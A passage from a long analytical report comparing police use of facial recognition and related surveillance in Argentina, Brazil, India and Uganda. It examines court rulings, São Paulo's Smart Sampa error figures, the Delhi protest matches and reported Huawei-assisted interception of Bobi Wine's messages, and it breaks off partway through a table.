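This was partly luck, because Gallardo was removed from the case only after he had collected the evidence, which Liberatori could then use. Had he been removed earlier, she might have had little more than the arguments about privacy and bias.

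### What the ruling did not reach

The system was still suspended when Amnesty published its report in August 2026, but in November 2025 the city had bought access to Clearview AI, an American service that searches more than 70 billion face images collected from the internet. In March 2026 the city told Amnesty that neither its government nor its police were using Clearview, because of the court orders. If that is true, the ruling still constrains officials who want to do more, but the only evidence is the city's own statement. The city has also kept spending on cameras. The contracts Amnesty examined total about $48 million and include 3,400 new cameras, so a future government could restart face searches quickly if a court let it.

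The ruling also binds only one city. Brodersen, a journalist at the newspaper *Clarín*, reports active facial recognition in the province of Salta and the municipality of Tigre, and new projects in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes. Researchers he interviewed counted six active schemes in Argentina, up from four in 2021.

### The national AI unit

In July 2024 Argentina's security ministry created a Unit of Artificial Intelligence Applied to Security. Its powers include monitoring social media, recognising faces in live video, and using machine learning on past crime records to predict future crimes. The ministry created the unit by resolution, without a vote in Congress, and the resolution does not provide for outside oversight.

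The unit seems to have done little so far, at least in public. In 2025 the ministry told Amnesty that it was still working on the unit's rules. In February 2026 it said that four of the five federal forces had no active systems connected with the unit, but its answer did not cover the Federal Police, the force most likely to have one. Amnesty found no detailed record of predictive software purchases, although secret contracts would not appear in the public procurement data it used.

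Other national measures have gone further. The cybercrime directorate that houses the unit took part in buying a Clearview licence for $33,500. It also took part in buying Maltego, software that collects and links information from social media and other open sources, for about $239,000. A decree of June 2025 lets the Federal Police monitor open social media without a judge's permission. The ministry says the Federal Police use facial recognition only retrospectively, in investigations that a judge has authorised. Amnesty could not establish how the Clearview licence is used.

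The best evidence about protests concerns drones. In September 2025 Patricia Bullrich, then security minister, said that the ministry's 69 new drones had no facial recognition and had nothing to do with demonstrations. Television footage from that March had already shown police flying one at a protest outside Congress. In February 2026 the Federal Police published a video, filmed at a demonstration, in which an officer explains that the drones' zoom provides images for later facial recognition, "and thus to identify people". The video contradicts Bullrich's account of what the drones are for, but it doesn't show that police have identified any protester.

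Amnesty also interviewed 21 people in Buenos Aires, including journalists, pensioners and activists. All believed that the authorities watched them or at least knew who they were, and some had become more selective about which protests they attended. Amnesty chose the interviewees for their exposure to surveillance, so the results cannot show how common this chilling effect is. Police had also used force at many of the same protests, so people who stay home may fear violence more than surveillance, and interviews cannot easily separate the two.

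### Smart Sampa

Brazilian police use facial recognition far more widely. O Jacaré's *Estudo aponta riscos de tecnologias de reconhecimento facial* (2025) reports that a study by public defenders and university researchers counted 376 active projects in April 2025 that could watch almost 83 million people, about 40% of the population. The largest is Smart Sampa, run by the city of São Paulo. Its network reached 40,000 cameras in September 2025, half of them belonging to businesses, apartment blocks and other private owners who had agreed to connect them.

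When the software finds a close enough resemblance between a passer-by and a wanted person, a municipal guard operator compares the images and checks that the arrest warrant is still active. If both checks succeed, a patrol stops the person. If the guards cannot establish the person's identity on the spot, they take the person to a police station. The city has published results for the first year in the Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Relatório de Transparência* and *Segundo Relatório de Transparência*.

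| Outcome | November 2024 to May 2025 | May to November 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People stopped | 1,246 | 1,334 |
| Arrested on a valid warrant | 1,153 | 1,198 |
| Released on the spot | 11 | 7 |
| Taken to a station, then released | 82 | 129 |
| – because the warrant was out of date | 53 | 88 |
| – because the face did not match | 23 | 36 |
| – because of another error in the records | 6 | 5 |

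The city's claim that facial recognition errors led to no arrests depends on what counts as an arrest, because guards took 59 people to a police station after matching them with somebody else. In December 2025, just after the period the table covers, an 80-year-old pensioner spent hours in custody because the system had wrongly matched him with a rapist, according to BSS/AFP's *Sao Paulo AI policing nabs criminals, and a few innocents* (2026).

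Errors became more common in the second half-year. Of the people they stopped, guards took almost 10% to a station and then released them, up from under 7%. The city had raised its similarity threshold from 90% to 92%, which should have reduced false matches. But the watchlist had grown from about 80,000 faces to 172,000, and a longer list produces more false alerts. The city cites the longer list and the larger number of cameras as part of the explanation.

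As a rough comparison, London's Metropolitan Police counted one false alert for every 84 arrests in 2025, while São Paulo took one wrongly matched person to a station for every 40 arrests. The real gap is probably wider, because São Paulo's figure leaves out false alerts that operators discarded. The city does not publish the number of faces scanned or the total number of alerts, so outsiders cannot calculate an error rate like the Met's.

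Most mistaken detentions resulted from outdated warrant records rather than faulty face matching. In 141 cases the software identified the right person, but a court had already cancelled the warrant or the case had ended, and the national database still listed the warrant as active. In November 2025 armed police entered a mental health centre during a therapy session and handcuffed a patient, then released him hours later because his warrant was no longer valid. City officials blame the judiciary for such errors. They also say the detention is necessary because it allows the police to ask for the record to be corrected, although people can be held for several hours.

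### Who is on the list

Judges issue the warrants behind Smart Sampa's watchlist, so the police have far less discretion than South Wales police had under their early rules. The list is still broader than the city's publicity about dangerous criminals suggests. Almost half of the arrests fall under "other" offences, and nearly all the people arrested in that category owed child support, according to a critical report cited by BSS/AFP. Brazilian courts can jail people for such debts, so the arrests are lawful. Amarilis Costa, a lawyer who co-wrote the report, calls this use "civil control", though parents who are owed the money may well disagree.

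The evidence on race is poor. J1 Diário reported that a city councillor, in the suit against the original tender, stated that 90.5% of people arrested through facial recognition in earlier Brazilian trials were Black. This figure alone is not enough to distinguish biased software from biased warrants or from the choice of camera locations. Doing so would require data on the racial make-up of the watchlist and of the crowds that passed the cameras.

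Smart Sampa's own figures don't settle whether the system is racially biased. In the second half-year, the city had no racial data for 49% of the people arrested. Of those with a recorded race, 58% were Black or *parda* (mixed race), compared with a little over 40% of the city's residents. Race is missing for 27 of the 36 people taken in after a false match. The other nine records may be useless, since the city takes race from the warrant, which describes the wanted person, not the person detained by mistake. The guards could easily fix this by recording the race of everyone they wrongly take to a station.

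### The case on crime

By March 2026 the city credited Smart Sampa with capturing 2,915 fugitives and arresting 4,010 people caught in the act, without any use of firearms, according to Correio da Manhã's *Smart Sampa auxiliou em 4 mil prisões em flagrante em São Paulo* (2026). One fugitive, a 70-year-old man sentenced to 32 years for raping a vulnerable person, had been on the run for six years when the cameras recognised him entering a clinic. The system also located 63 missing people in its second six months. ABCD Jornal's *Smart Sampa alcança a marca de 1.000 foragidos da Justiça capturados* cites a poll in which 89% of residents approved of the programme.

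The arrests of fugitives are a real benefit of facial recognition. Arrests of people caught in the act are weaker evidence for it, because an operator watching an ordinary camera can also see a robbery.

The city also points to a fall of nearly 15% in robberies in 2025. Like the Croydon figure, this compares one place with its own past. Only 113 of the 1,198 fugitives arrested in the second half-year had warrants recorded as robbery. That is few for a city of 12 million, so a large effect would have to come mostly from deterrence or from the cameras' other uses. The one independent test, Monteiro's *Public Security, Algorithmic Surveillance and Constitucional Safeguards*, used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in crime where a policy applies with the change where it does not, to remove trends common to both. It found no statistically significant effect on crime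 or on police productivity. But the programme is young, and a study of this kind could easily miss a modest benefit.

### Why São Paulo's courts let it proceed

In the councillor's suit, a judge briefly suspended the Smart Sampa tender, but in May 2023 the state's Court of Justice allowed it to go ahead, as Agência Brasil's *São Paulo to have facial recognition cameras* (2023) reported. The city had not yet installed any cameras under the programme, so the councillor could only argue about what might go wrong, whereas ODIA's case eventually rested on records of what police had done. Argentina and Brazil have similar rule-of-law scores, and this difference in evidence probably explains more of the difference in outcomes than any general difference between their courts.

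Legislation has not filled the gap. São Paulo's Smart Sampa system is based on a 2024 municipal decree, and Brazil's general data protection law largely excludes public security. Câmara Municipal de São Paulo's *Justificativa* (2026) describes a bill, submitted to the city council that year, to extend smart monitoring around hospitals, clinics and bus stops. The city's technology company, Prodam, is also offering the system to every other Brazilian city, according to its *Ficha de produto Smart Sampa*. Few local politicians have much reason to object to the system, which has 89% approval.

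The claim that Global South countries lack effective safeguards is too broad. Argentine judges obtained better evidence about police searches than the British judges had in Bridges, and their ruling has lasted. São Paulo's safeguards include judicial warrants, human checks and published error counts. Most people wrongly detained there seem to have been held for hours rather than days, though the city's reports do not mention compensation for any of them.

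São Paulo's safeguards protect mainly against mistakes and less against deliberate misuse. There seems to be no well-documented case of police using Smart Sampa to identify protesters, but the system can find people who are not fugitives. When the city's security secretary, Orlando Morando, demonstrated it to AFP, he uploaded a photograph of himself, and within seconds the screen showed him at various places around the city. An operator could presumably do the same with a photograph of a journalist or a union leader. Such a search would not appear in the published reports, which count only stops that follow an alert. To detect it, a Brazilian judge would have to compare, as Gallardo did, the system's search records with the list of people police were allowed to look for.

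## India: facial recognition at protests

India is just below Brazil on the rule-of-law index, and its Supreme Court can strike down even constitutional amendments. In 2017 the court recognised a constitutional right to privacy. Delhi police have nevertheless used facial recognition on protesters since 2019, and Indian courts have not yet decided whether this is lawful.

### From missing children to protesters

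Delhi Police began using facial recognition in 2018 to look for missing children. The Delhi High Court, which was hearing a case about such children, backed comparing their photographs with those of children living in care homes. Police told the court that year that the software was about 2% accurate, and in 2019 the ministry responsible for children said it could not even tell boys from girls.

In December 2019, large crowds protested against a new citizenship law that favours non-Muslim migrants from neighbouring countries. Fazal (2019), in *Delhi Police Use Facial Recognition Technology To Identify Miscreants During Protests*, reported that police were using the technology at protests for the first time and collecting bulk data on participants. Fazal relied on unnamed sources, but *The Surveillance State Comes to India's Gen Z Protests* (2026), from the Center for the Study of Organized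 Hate (CSOH), also mentions reported use at those protests. It refers to a 2019 newspaper report that police had compiled a dataset of "habitual protesters". No statute limited the software to finding children, so police could use it for other purposes without anyone's permission.

In February 2020, riots between Hindus and Muslims in north-east Delhi killed 53 people, most of them Muslims. The home minister, Amit Shah, told Parliament the next month that facial recognition had identified more than 1,100 people, and that officials had given the software data from voter cards and driving licences. Officials used the software after the riots, on recordings of the violence.

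The Wire's *As AI Took Over Policing in Delhi, Who Bore the Brunt?* describes one of the resulting cases, the murder of a policeman named Ratan Lal. The investigating officer said police had identified all the accused with facial recognition software and a program that enhances video. A prosecutor told the Delhi High Court that the enhancement program was enough to establish a person's identity.

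Finding the killers of a policeman is a legitimate use, and some or all of the matches may be right. But the Michigan report that led to Robert Williams's arrest included a warning that a match was only a lead, while the Delhi prosecutor argued nearly the opposite. Enhancement can make a blurred face look clearer without recovering detail the camera never recorded. Williams was in custody for about 30 hours, while many of the Delhi accused spent years in prison with no trial expected soon.

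### An 80% match

Delhi Police said, in reply to a freedom-of-information request filed in 2022, that they treat a similarity score of 80% as a positive match. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, reported that police class weaker results as false positives that need further evidence. Officers could therefore keep investigating a person whose score was below 80%.

The 80% figure is a point on the software's own scale, not the probability that a match is correct. São Paulo's 92% is not necessarily stricter, because a different program may give the same pair of photographs a different score. To know what 80% means, outsiders would need a test showing how many false matches the software makes at that setting, using street footage and a database of realistic size. Police have published successes instead. The Patriot's *Facial recognition CCTV network to expand across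 Delhi under Safe City Project* gives police figures for five stations where the cameras helped to solve a total of 39 cases. Without a count of wrong matches, that total can't show whether the cameras are reliable.

In reply to the 2022 request, police also said that they generally reserved the software for missing people, serious crimes and unidentified bodies, according to *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026). A. A. Rahim, an opposition member of parliament, has brought this challenge in the Supreme Court. He argues that no rule governs what may happen to people after a match or requires police to tell them about the match.

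### Cameras at the exam protests

In June 2026, students and youth groups began a sit-in and hunger strike, with police permission, at Jantar Mantar, the usual site for demonstrations in central Delhi. They were protesting leaked question papers for NEET, the national entrance exam for medical schools. A youth movement called the Cockroach Janta Party (CJP) led the protest, and according to Rahim, the crowd peaked at over 10,000.

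On 20 July protesters marched towards Parliament, and police attacked the march with batons and tear gas. The Supreme Court of India's *Shailendra Mani Tripathi versus Union of India* (2026) lists allegations that police also fired pellets and rubber bullets, and that one boy lost his sight. None of these methods requires facial recognition. The government denied any excesses and said that violent people in the crowd had seriously injured more than 280 officers.

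Rahim's petition describes the equipment at the site. These are allegations, though he attaches press reports and some procurement records.

| Equipment | Alleged or reported use | Further evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Ikshana" van | Live matching of faces from its cameras | A journalist's video of a screen inside |
| Four units at entrances and exits | Matching against a police database | Police statements to the press |
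| AjnaLens smart glasses | Matching by officers on foot | Records of the purchase |
| "Abhigyan" phone app | Checking fingerprints against a national database | Not stated |
| Drones, body cameras and officers' own phones | Filming the crowd | The government agrees that police film protests |

The News Minute's *Explained* reports footage of officers wearing Meta smart glasses, a consumer product, so police may have used two kinds of glasses, one of them only for filming. Rahim also says that plain-clothes officers did some of the filming and that police put up no signs about the cameras. London police, by contrast, put up signs before they scan a street.

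The same petition includes a report that officers threatened to send photographs of young protesters to their parents and colleges. If they did, it would be an efficient way to frighten students. An officer who already knew a student's name would need only a phone camera, but facial recognition would matter if officers used it to learn the name.

### The 2,873 matches

On 18 August Delhi Police told the Supreme Court that their system had identified 2,873 people with criminal records at Jantar Mantar between 20 and 26 July. Roy reports in *Facial recognition tech used at CJP protests* that 92 of them were linked to more than ten cases each. Police said the database covered people accused of serious offences and left out petty matters such as traffic fines. Because trials in India take many years, a database of accused people can include many who have not been convicted.

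The police also said that the system does not capture or profile everyone at a protest. That claim can be true only of the data the system keeps, because the software must process every sufficiently clear face in the footage to rule out a match.

The total of 2,873 is surprisingly high. Even if 100,000 different people came to Jantar Mantar that week, ten times the reported peak crowd, about one in 35 would have been accused of a serious crime. Part of the explanation may be that hardened criminals had infiltrated the protest, as the government's lawyer, Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, had already told the court. False matches may also have contributed. The size of the database is unknown, but if it held a million faces, software that erred once in ten million comparisons would wrongly flag almost 10% of innocent passers-by.

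Direct evidence of errors is available second-hand in Civilsdaily's *Police camera ‘caught’ murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a news summary on an exam-coaching site. The summary describes a check of police, prison and court records for 205 of the people identified. At least 25 were in Delhi prisons on the dates when the system placed them at the protest.

Those 25 are about 12% of the people checked, and the share of wrong matches is probably higher. Somebody in prison can appear on the list only through an error, but an error can also name a person who was free and at home, and prison records would not reveal that. Let *f* be the share of all matches that are wrong and *q* the share of people in the database who were in prison that week. If wrong matches fall on prisoners in proportion to their numbers in the database, then

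*f* × *q* ≈ 25/205 ≈ 0.12.

About half of the matches would be wrong if a quarter of the people in the database were in prison, and about a quarter would be wrong if half were. These estimates are rough because whoever checked the records may have picked people with long criminal histories, who are more likely to be in prison, and because prison records also contain errors. Even so, it is hard to conclude from these figures that the system is reliable.

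A match could remove a legal protection that the Supreme Court had given to everyone else. On 28 July the court had barred police from taking coercive measures against the protesting students, with an exception for "persons with criminal antecedents". Civilsdaily reports that the court later quashed every criminal case arising from the protests but let the government proceed against the 2,873. The prisoners can prove that they were not at the protests, but a man with an old charge who spent that week at home, and whom the software confused with a student, may have no way to do so.

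Madhyamam's *Delhi Police tells SC facial recognition used only to catch ‘criminals’* reports that police said investigators would examine only those among the 2,873 who had serious past cases, such as murder or rape. That limit is sensible, but it suggests that some of the others had lesser records, which does not fit well with the police description of the database.

### Which faces the police could search

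The dispute over databases began with a video that Ila Kazmi, an independent journalist, filmed on 23 July. It shows a screen in the van that appeared to display protesters' faces beside names, matched photographs and match scores. The video supports the police account if everyone identified on the screen had a criminal record, but if ordinary students were identified, the police were searching something much larger than a criminal database. CSOH concedes that the clip is too short to establish which is true.

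Unnamed police officers told newspapers that police searched only for "criminals, absconders, history-sheeters, and Bad Characters". Police stations keep files on history-sheeters because of past offences or suspicion, and "bad character" is an old police label that does not require a conviction. The list therefore covers more than people accused of serious crimes. The CJP asked whether police had also used Aadhaar, the national identity system, which holds biometric data on more than a billion people.

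Mehta's remarks in court did not clear this up. According to Live Law's (2026) live blog of the Supreme Court hearing on 3 August, a lawyer said that the government could have identified everyone at the protest only through facial recognition, and Mehta replied that it was also "social media and other things". A passing reply in a live blog is weak evidence, but it suggests that the authorities had been identifying protesters in general, whereas two weeks later the police described a search limited to people with records.

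In 2020 Shah, the home minister, said that police had searched civil records for rioters. His statement is the best reason to take the suspicion seriously, but it does not prove that police did the same in 2026. The system's search logs would probably show which databases it used, but the police have not published them.

### Police records and prediction

India has been linking its police and civil databases for years. The Crime and Criminal Tracking Network and Systems (CCTNS) connects more than 15,000 police stations and holds photographs of suspects and convicts. It feeds the National Intelligence Grid (NATGRID), which officers can use to search identity, travel, bank and phone records. *India is Building Surveillance Infrastructure on Broken Data and Bad Policing* (Babu, 2026) reports that in July 2025 the head of NATGRID urged state police forces to use it for predictive policing. By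 December, NATGRID was reportedly receiving 45,000 requests a month. Most of those could be ordinary searches for named suspects, so the figure is weak evidence of predictive use.

Delhi also has an older system called CMAPS, which maps crime partly from calls to the police emergency number. Vidushi Marda and Shivangi Narayan studied it on site and reported in 2020 that its data over-represented poor settlements. Patrols that follow such a map will tend to make that imbalance worse.

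Asvatha Babu, an independent researcher, found similar problems in how police collect and record data. She studied the facial recognition app that police in the southern state of Tamil Nadu have used on patrol since 2021, and interviewed officers and data entry staff. Staff had instructions to collect photographs of "bad characters" and "suspects" even if they were not part of any case. The software that converted Tamil names into English letters often made mistakes, and rushed staff left fields blank. Muslims, tribal communities and Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, are already over-represented in crime data.

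Some officers admitted to Babu that they had unlawfully detained people on "instinct" after the app found no match. Accurate software does not protect an innocent person from this kind of detention. If officers act on a match but ignore the lack of one, the app can only increase the number of people they detain.

Babu's most serious example is Vignesh, a 25-year-old Dalit man. During a routine stop, a face search turned up a minor pending case. Police then chased him, and he died after they tortured him in custody. The torture itself did not involve facial recognition, and Babu does not claim to know exactly how the search led to the chase, but without the search, officers might have let him go. By comparison, when London police stopped Shaun Thompson because of facial recognition, they delayed him for half an hour.

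Her interviews cover one app in one state and cannot show how common these practices are. Delhi police say they searched only for people already in their records. The interviews make that less reassuring, because in Tamil Nadu, at least, a person can be added to police records without being accused of anything.

### Privacy without a statute

Every challenge to these systems is based on the Supreme Court's 2017 ruling in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*. Nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right that people do not lose by being in a public place. Any intrusion must pass a proportionality test much like the one in Bridges. In his petition, Rahim cites this ruling and a later one on Aadhaar to argue that the state must also choose the least restrictive option.

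South Wales Police failed the first step of the British test, which requires a basis in law, and Delhi Police's position on that step appears weaker. India's Parliament has not passed a statute on police use of facial recognition, and the Delhi Police standing orders on protests, which Rahim attached to his petition, do not mention biometric data. Rahim argues that standing orders could not provide the legal basis even if they did, because the executive writes them and Puttaswamy requires an enacted law.

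Neither of two statutes clearly gives police a legal basis for using facial recognition at protests. The Criminal Procedure (Identification) Act of 2022 lets police take measurements, including biometric ones, from convicts and people they have arrested, among others, but has no provision for collecting them from a crowd. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 gives people rights over their data, but it exempts much of the work of preventing and investigating crime and lets the central government exempt whole state agencies on grounds such as public order. These exemptions free police from duties without giving them new powers, so the 2023 act probably does not supply the missing legal basis, but it does remove protections that protesters could otherwise have relied on.

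The government has a respectable argument for filming protests. Mehta told the Delhi High Court on 24 July that police film every protest under standing orders that follow from Supreme Court directions, and that organisers agree to those orders. Protesters also film themselves and post the footage. If somebody throws a stone, the recording helps police find that person. ANI's *Delhi HC Hears Arguments on Protest Surveillance, Right to Privacy* (2026) quotes him as calling a claim of privacy in a public place "ironical". Recordings can also help protesters. The Supreme Court ordered police to preserve their recordings partly because it was considering an inquiry into police violence.

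Mehta's argument justifies cameras much better than it justifies face searches. Someone who joins a crowd of 10,000 accepts being seen, but until recently could expect the police not to learn most people's names. Nandita Rao, the petitioner's lawyer in that case, said that a journalist who misuses a recording can face legal consequences, while no comparable safeguard covers official recordings. She pointed out that even phone tapping has a protocol, and asked the court to make the police explain theirs for protest footage.

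### The hearings of July and August

Rao's client was Aishe Ghosh, a politician and former student leader who had taken part in the sit-in. At the hearing on 20 July, Mehta denied that the police were conducting surveillance: "There is no snooping. There is no surveillance" (Srivastava 2026, *Ensuring law and order, not snooping*). The police's later count of people identified by facial recognition begins on the day of the hearing.

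The judges asked whether Delhi had ever written the protest guidelines that the Supreme Court called for in 2018. After the longer hearing on 24 July, they postponed the case to 27 July and then to 28 July. *'Let Things Cool Down Further'* (Thapliyal, 2026) takes its title from a remark by the court. On 28 July the judges suggested that Ghosh file a new petition that took account of the police procedures and the data protection act, according to *Jantar Mantar Protests* (Prasad, 2026). By then, the scanning she had complained about had run for at least a week, and the court had not ruled on it.

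The Supreme Court moved faster that day, but its order dealt with police violence and arrests and did not restrict facial recognition. The court protected students from coercive measures, told states to release detained children who had no criminal history, and barred officials from publishing protesters' personal details. According to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2026), by the 3 August hearing the education minister had resigned and the government had promised to withdraw the cases against students, though its lawyers were still arguing about how to do so.

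On 13 August the Supreme Court agreed to hear Rahim's petition along with earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *SC to test legality of Delhi Police use of facial recognition* (2026) reports that the judges issued notice to the government and the police commissioner, which requires them to respond. Rahim wants the court to stop indiscriminate biometric surveillance of peaceful assemblies until Parliament passes a law on it. The Pioneer's *SC to hear plea against Delhi Police's facial recognition use at protest* (2026) reports that he also wants the databases and supplier contracts disclosed and a way for people to have data deleted. The police filed their affidavit about the 2,873 on 18 August. The court had not decided the case when the next large protest took place.

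### The detentions of 10 October

The CJP called that protest for 10 October at Jantar Mantar to demand that the chief election commissioner resign over a revision of the electoral rolls. The authorities refused permission, and police across Delhi and the surrounding region stopped most protesters before they could assemble.

Counts of the detained vary widely. Police reported around 500 detentions on the day, plus nearly 50 people with criminal histories, according to Open Magazine's *Around 500 Detained as Delhi Tightens Security at Jantar Mantar Protest* (2026). *Guilty Until Proven Peaceful Under India's Preemptive Policing Crackdown* (Sinha, 2026) cites a newspaper count of over 5,000, and Hindustan Times' *7,000 detained, New Delhi deserted* (2026) gives the highest figure, 7,000. The counts probably differ partly because they cover different areas. Hindustan Times' *IGI to Jantar Mantar*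 lists, place by place, more than 800 people detained around the protest site, smaller groups elsewhere in the city, and over 4,000 across the wider capital region.

Police found many of these people by ordinary methods. Hindustan Times' *Deployment, detention, surveillance* (2026) describes officers collecting organisers' personal details, tracking their movements and checking hotel registers. Sinha, a fellow at the news site Tech Policy Press, reports that intelligence units also monitored at least 200 groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Instagram, and drew up one list of about 500 organisers and another of roughly 100 independent reporters. Police then phoned people, visited their homes and took some off trains. They also detained three CJP leaders arriving at the airport.

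This may have been automated surveillance at scale, as Sinha describes it, but a few dozen officers could join and read 200 chat groups, and an airline's passenger list is enough to meet someone off a plane. The evidence that police used facial recognition that day is also weak. Sinha writes that cameras identified thousands of protesters, but the source he links is about the 2,873 matches in July. A newspaper preview of the police plan for 10 October listed facial recognition, which suggests that police meant to use it, but not that it led to any detentions.

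The measures that did most to keep people away applied to everyone, so officials didn't need to identify anyone to use them. Authorities restricted access to the Metro, and police barricaded the main roads. In July the home ministry had also ordered the suspension of mobile internet near Jantar Mantar. Facial recognition helps police pick particular people out of a crowd, and they had much less need to do that once they had prevented most of the crowd from forming.

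Police also detained people preventively. On 15 October they told the Supreme Court that they had released detainees within hours, well under the 24-hour limit, and had not jailed them. Hindustan Times' *‘Hot, fresh, good meals’* (2026) takes its title from the police account of the care detainees received. Even if everything the police said is true, a few hours in detention were enough to keep someone from attending a one-day protest.

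Under the National Security Act, the police also had the much harsher power to hold people for up to 12 months. Amnesty International UK objects that detainees have no right to a lawyer and may wait 15 days to learn the grounds for their detention. Deccan Chronicle's *Why Delhi Police’s Preventive Detention Powers Extension Is Drawing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 7 July officials renewed the power until 18 October. Police called the renewal routine, and the 24-hour limit they cited for 10 October comes from the ordinary criminal code. But anyone the software identifies at an Indian protest could be detained under a law of this kind, a risk that people do not face for attending a march in Britain.

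Police sometimes restrict people's movements without claiming a legal power to do so. In August a man told the Delhi High Court (2026) that he was not being allowed to leave a friend's home. Lawyers for the police replied that he was not under arrest in any case, but that they feared he might go to Jantar Mantar to protest.

### When the ruling comes late

Indian judges can act within days when they choose to. The Supreme Court's order of 28 July came eight days after the violence, and in October it received a sworn police account within five days of the detentions. These steps protected people or put officials on the record. The court has been much slower to decide what surveillance police may conduct.

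In 2021, police in Hyderabad, Telangana, stopped the activist S. Q. Masood, told him to take off his Covid mask and photographed him. He challenged Telangana's use of facial recognition in the state's High Court, and the case is still pending more than four years later. A challenge to the 2022 act on biometric measurements has been before the Supreme Court since that year. Opponents of the Aadhaar scheme first went to the Supreme Court in 2012. By the time it ruled in 2018, over a billion people had enrolled. The judges upheld most of the scheme but struck down some of its uses.

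A late ruling still has some value because it can order police to delete data and it applies to later protests. Puttaswamy grew out of the Aadhaar litigation, and without that ruling Rahim would have little to argue from. Judges who wait also have better evidence, as the Buenos Aires case showed, and the Delhi record has improved a good deal since Ghosh's first hearing, when the government denied any surveillance.

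But protesters need a ruling before the protest, or at least an interim order restricting the technology until the judges decide. The Buenos Aires judge suspended that city's system months before anyone ruled on its legality. The Supreme Court could have done the same in August by barring live face matching at peaceful assemblies until it had decided Rahim's case, and police would have kept their ordinary cameras. Such an order would not have saved the protest of 10 October, which police prevented mostly by other means, but people at later protests would not have had to guess whether a camera was checking their faces against a database.

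How much the court can still learn about July depends on which records the police have kept. Its order of 28 July covers video, radio records and protesters' "digital data", but does not specifically mention the software's search logs. Those logs could show whether the software in the van compared students' faces with a list of accused criminals or with the whole city's driving-licence records.

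## Uganda and Kenya: cameras, phone records and arrests

Security forces in Uganda and Kenya have abducted and killed critics of their governments. Delhi Police told a court how many people their cameras had picked out, but the Ugandan and Kenyan forces have given no such account, so it is often unclear whether surveillance technology helped them find anyone. Both countries have bought large camera systems, but Kenyan judges rule against the police far more often than Ugandan judges do. Comparing the two countries therefore helps to separate the effects of the technology from those of weak rule of law.

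### Uganda's camera system

In 2018 Uganda hired Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, to install street cameras with facial recognition across the country. The government paid at least $126 million, and police said the cameras were meant to cut violent crime. The capital, Kampala, soon had about 2,500 of its planned 3,200 cameras, according to Biometric Update's *Uganda invests $126M in CCTV with facial biometrics from Huawei*. The police had a fair argument for the purchase. A spokesperson said the force was short of officers and forensic experts, so detectives had to rely on interviewing witnesses.

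According to the South China Morning Post's *Uganda spends US$126 million on surveillance system with facial recognition from Huawei*, opposition leaders said that police were too corrupt and overworked to identify criminals from the footage, but would use it against demonstrators before the 2021 election. Both criticisms can be true if police work harder on political cases than on ordinary crime. More cameras would not have helped a Ugandan legal aid group that gave police video from its own security cameras in 2016. After months of investigation, police told the group that they had lost the file.

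Police said in a 2019 statement, quoted by BusinessDay, that they were already using facial recognition. CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University, notes that no judge oversees the system.

### The arrests of November 2020

On 18 and 19 November 2020, Ugandans protested against the arrest of two presidential candidates. One was Bobi Wine (Robert Kyagulanyi), a pop star turned politician. Amnesty International's *Uganda 2020* reports that 54 people were killed in those two days.

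Police then confirmed that the Huawei cameras had helped them track down some of the more than 836 suspects they had arrested, according to a Quartz Africa article reproduced in the AI Incident Database as *Uganda is using Huawei’s facial recognition tech to crack down on dissent* (2020). This statement is the best evidence that the cameras had a political use, because the police had no obvious reason to invent it, except perhaps to justify the cameras' cost.

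Police did not say how many of the 836 they had found this way, or whether software matched the faces or officers simply watched the recordings. Some of the suspects may have attacked people or property. Later accounts have also overstated the police claim. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* changes "some of" the 836 to all of them.

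President Yoweri Museveni, who has ruled since 1986, said the system had 83 monitoring centres and 522 operators. If the operators work in three shifts, each centre has about two on duty at a time. Two people cannot watch many live feeds closely but can search recordings after a protest, which fits what police described.

In an interview published as CIVICUS's *AI*, Wairagala Wakabi made the broader claim that Uganda uses its camera system to identify and monitor activists, opposition leaders and protesters, even after protests have ended. Wakabi runs the African internet policy group CIPESA and co-edited a 2026 study of camera systems in 11 African countries. The claim agrees with the 2020 police statement, but Wakabi did not describe a specific case.

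### Bobi Wine's messages

A better-documented case involves spyware. In 2018 a Ugandan police surveillance unit had orders to intercept Wine's encrypted messages. Its officers spent days trying to get into his WhatsApp and Skype conversations with spyware, but failed. According to senior security officials interviewed by The Wall Street Journal (2019), the officers then asked Huawei technicians working in their offices for help, and the technicians got into Wine's WhatsApp group within two days. The authorities stopped Wine's planned street rallies and arrested him and dozens of supporters.

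Huawei said it had never engaged in hacking and that its own investigation had cleared its employees. A Ugandan government spokesman confirmed that Huawei technicians worked with the police and intelligence agencies, but denied that the government was targeting Wine. The officials the newspaper cited were anonymous, though its reporters also saw internal police documents that named the engineers. The reporters did not find that Huawei's executives in China knew about the work or that anything special in the company's equipment had made it possible.

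The same investigation covered Zambia, where officials said that Huawei staff had helped police locate a group of opposition bloggers. Both governments and Huawei denied the report, according to DW's *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (2019). The Zambian denial is hard to believe because four months before the report came out, Zambia's ruling party had posted on Facebook that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked and arrested the bloggers.

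If the officials told the truth about Wine, this is one of the few cases in which outsiders can see what a surveillance tool added. The unit could not read the group's messages until it got outside help, and it then used them to stop a protest before it began. However, nothing in the account involves AI, and reading one group's messages took six officers and outside experts.

### The election of January 2026

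Museveni won a seventh term on 15 January 2026, in a vote held during a nationwide internet shutdown. A week later the army chief, Museveni's son Muhoozi Kainerugaba, said the authorities had detained 2,000 opposition supporters and killed 30, whom he called terrorists. Reuters could not verify either side's account of the violence (*Uganda detains 2 000 opposition supporters, kills 30 after disputed election*, 2026). Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026), which draws on 48 interviews, found that soldiers and police had probably killed at least 16 people between 15 and 18 January. Post-mortem reports on six of the dead gave gunshot wounds as the cause.

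Soldiers also took senior members of Wine's party, the National Unity Platform. Human Rights Watch treated two of these cases as enforced disappearances, meaning detentions the state refuses to acknowledge or explain. Accounts of the arrests give some idea of how much help the soldiers needed to find people.

| Person | Where security forces found them | Evidence of tracking |
| --- | --- | --- |
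| Jolly Tukamushaba, party deputy president | A hotel, late at night | None reported |
| Lina Zedriga, party deputy president | Her home | None reported |
| Buwembo Habib, party organiser | In a car, on the way to a rally | None reported |
| About 200 polling agents | A party official's home, during training | None reported |

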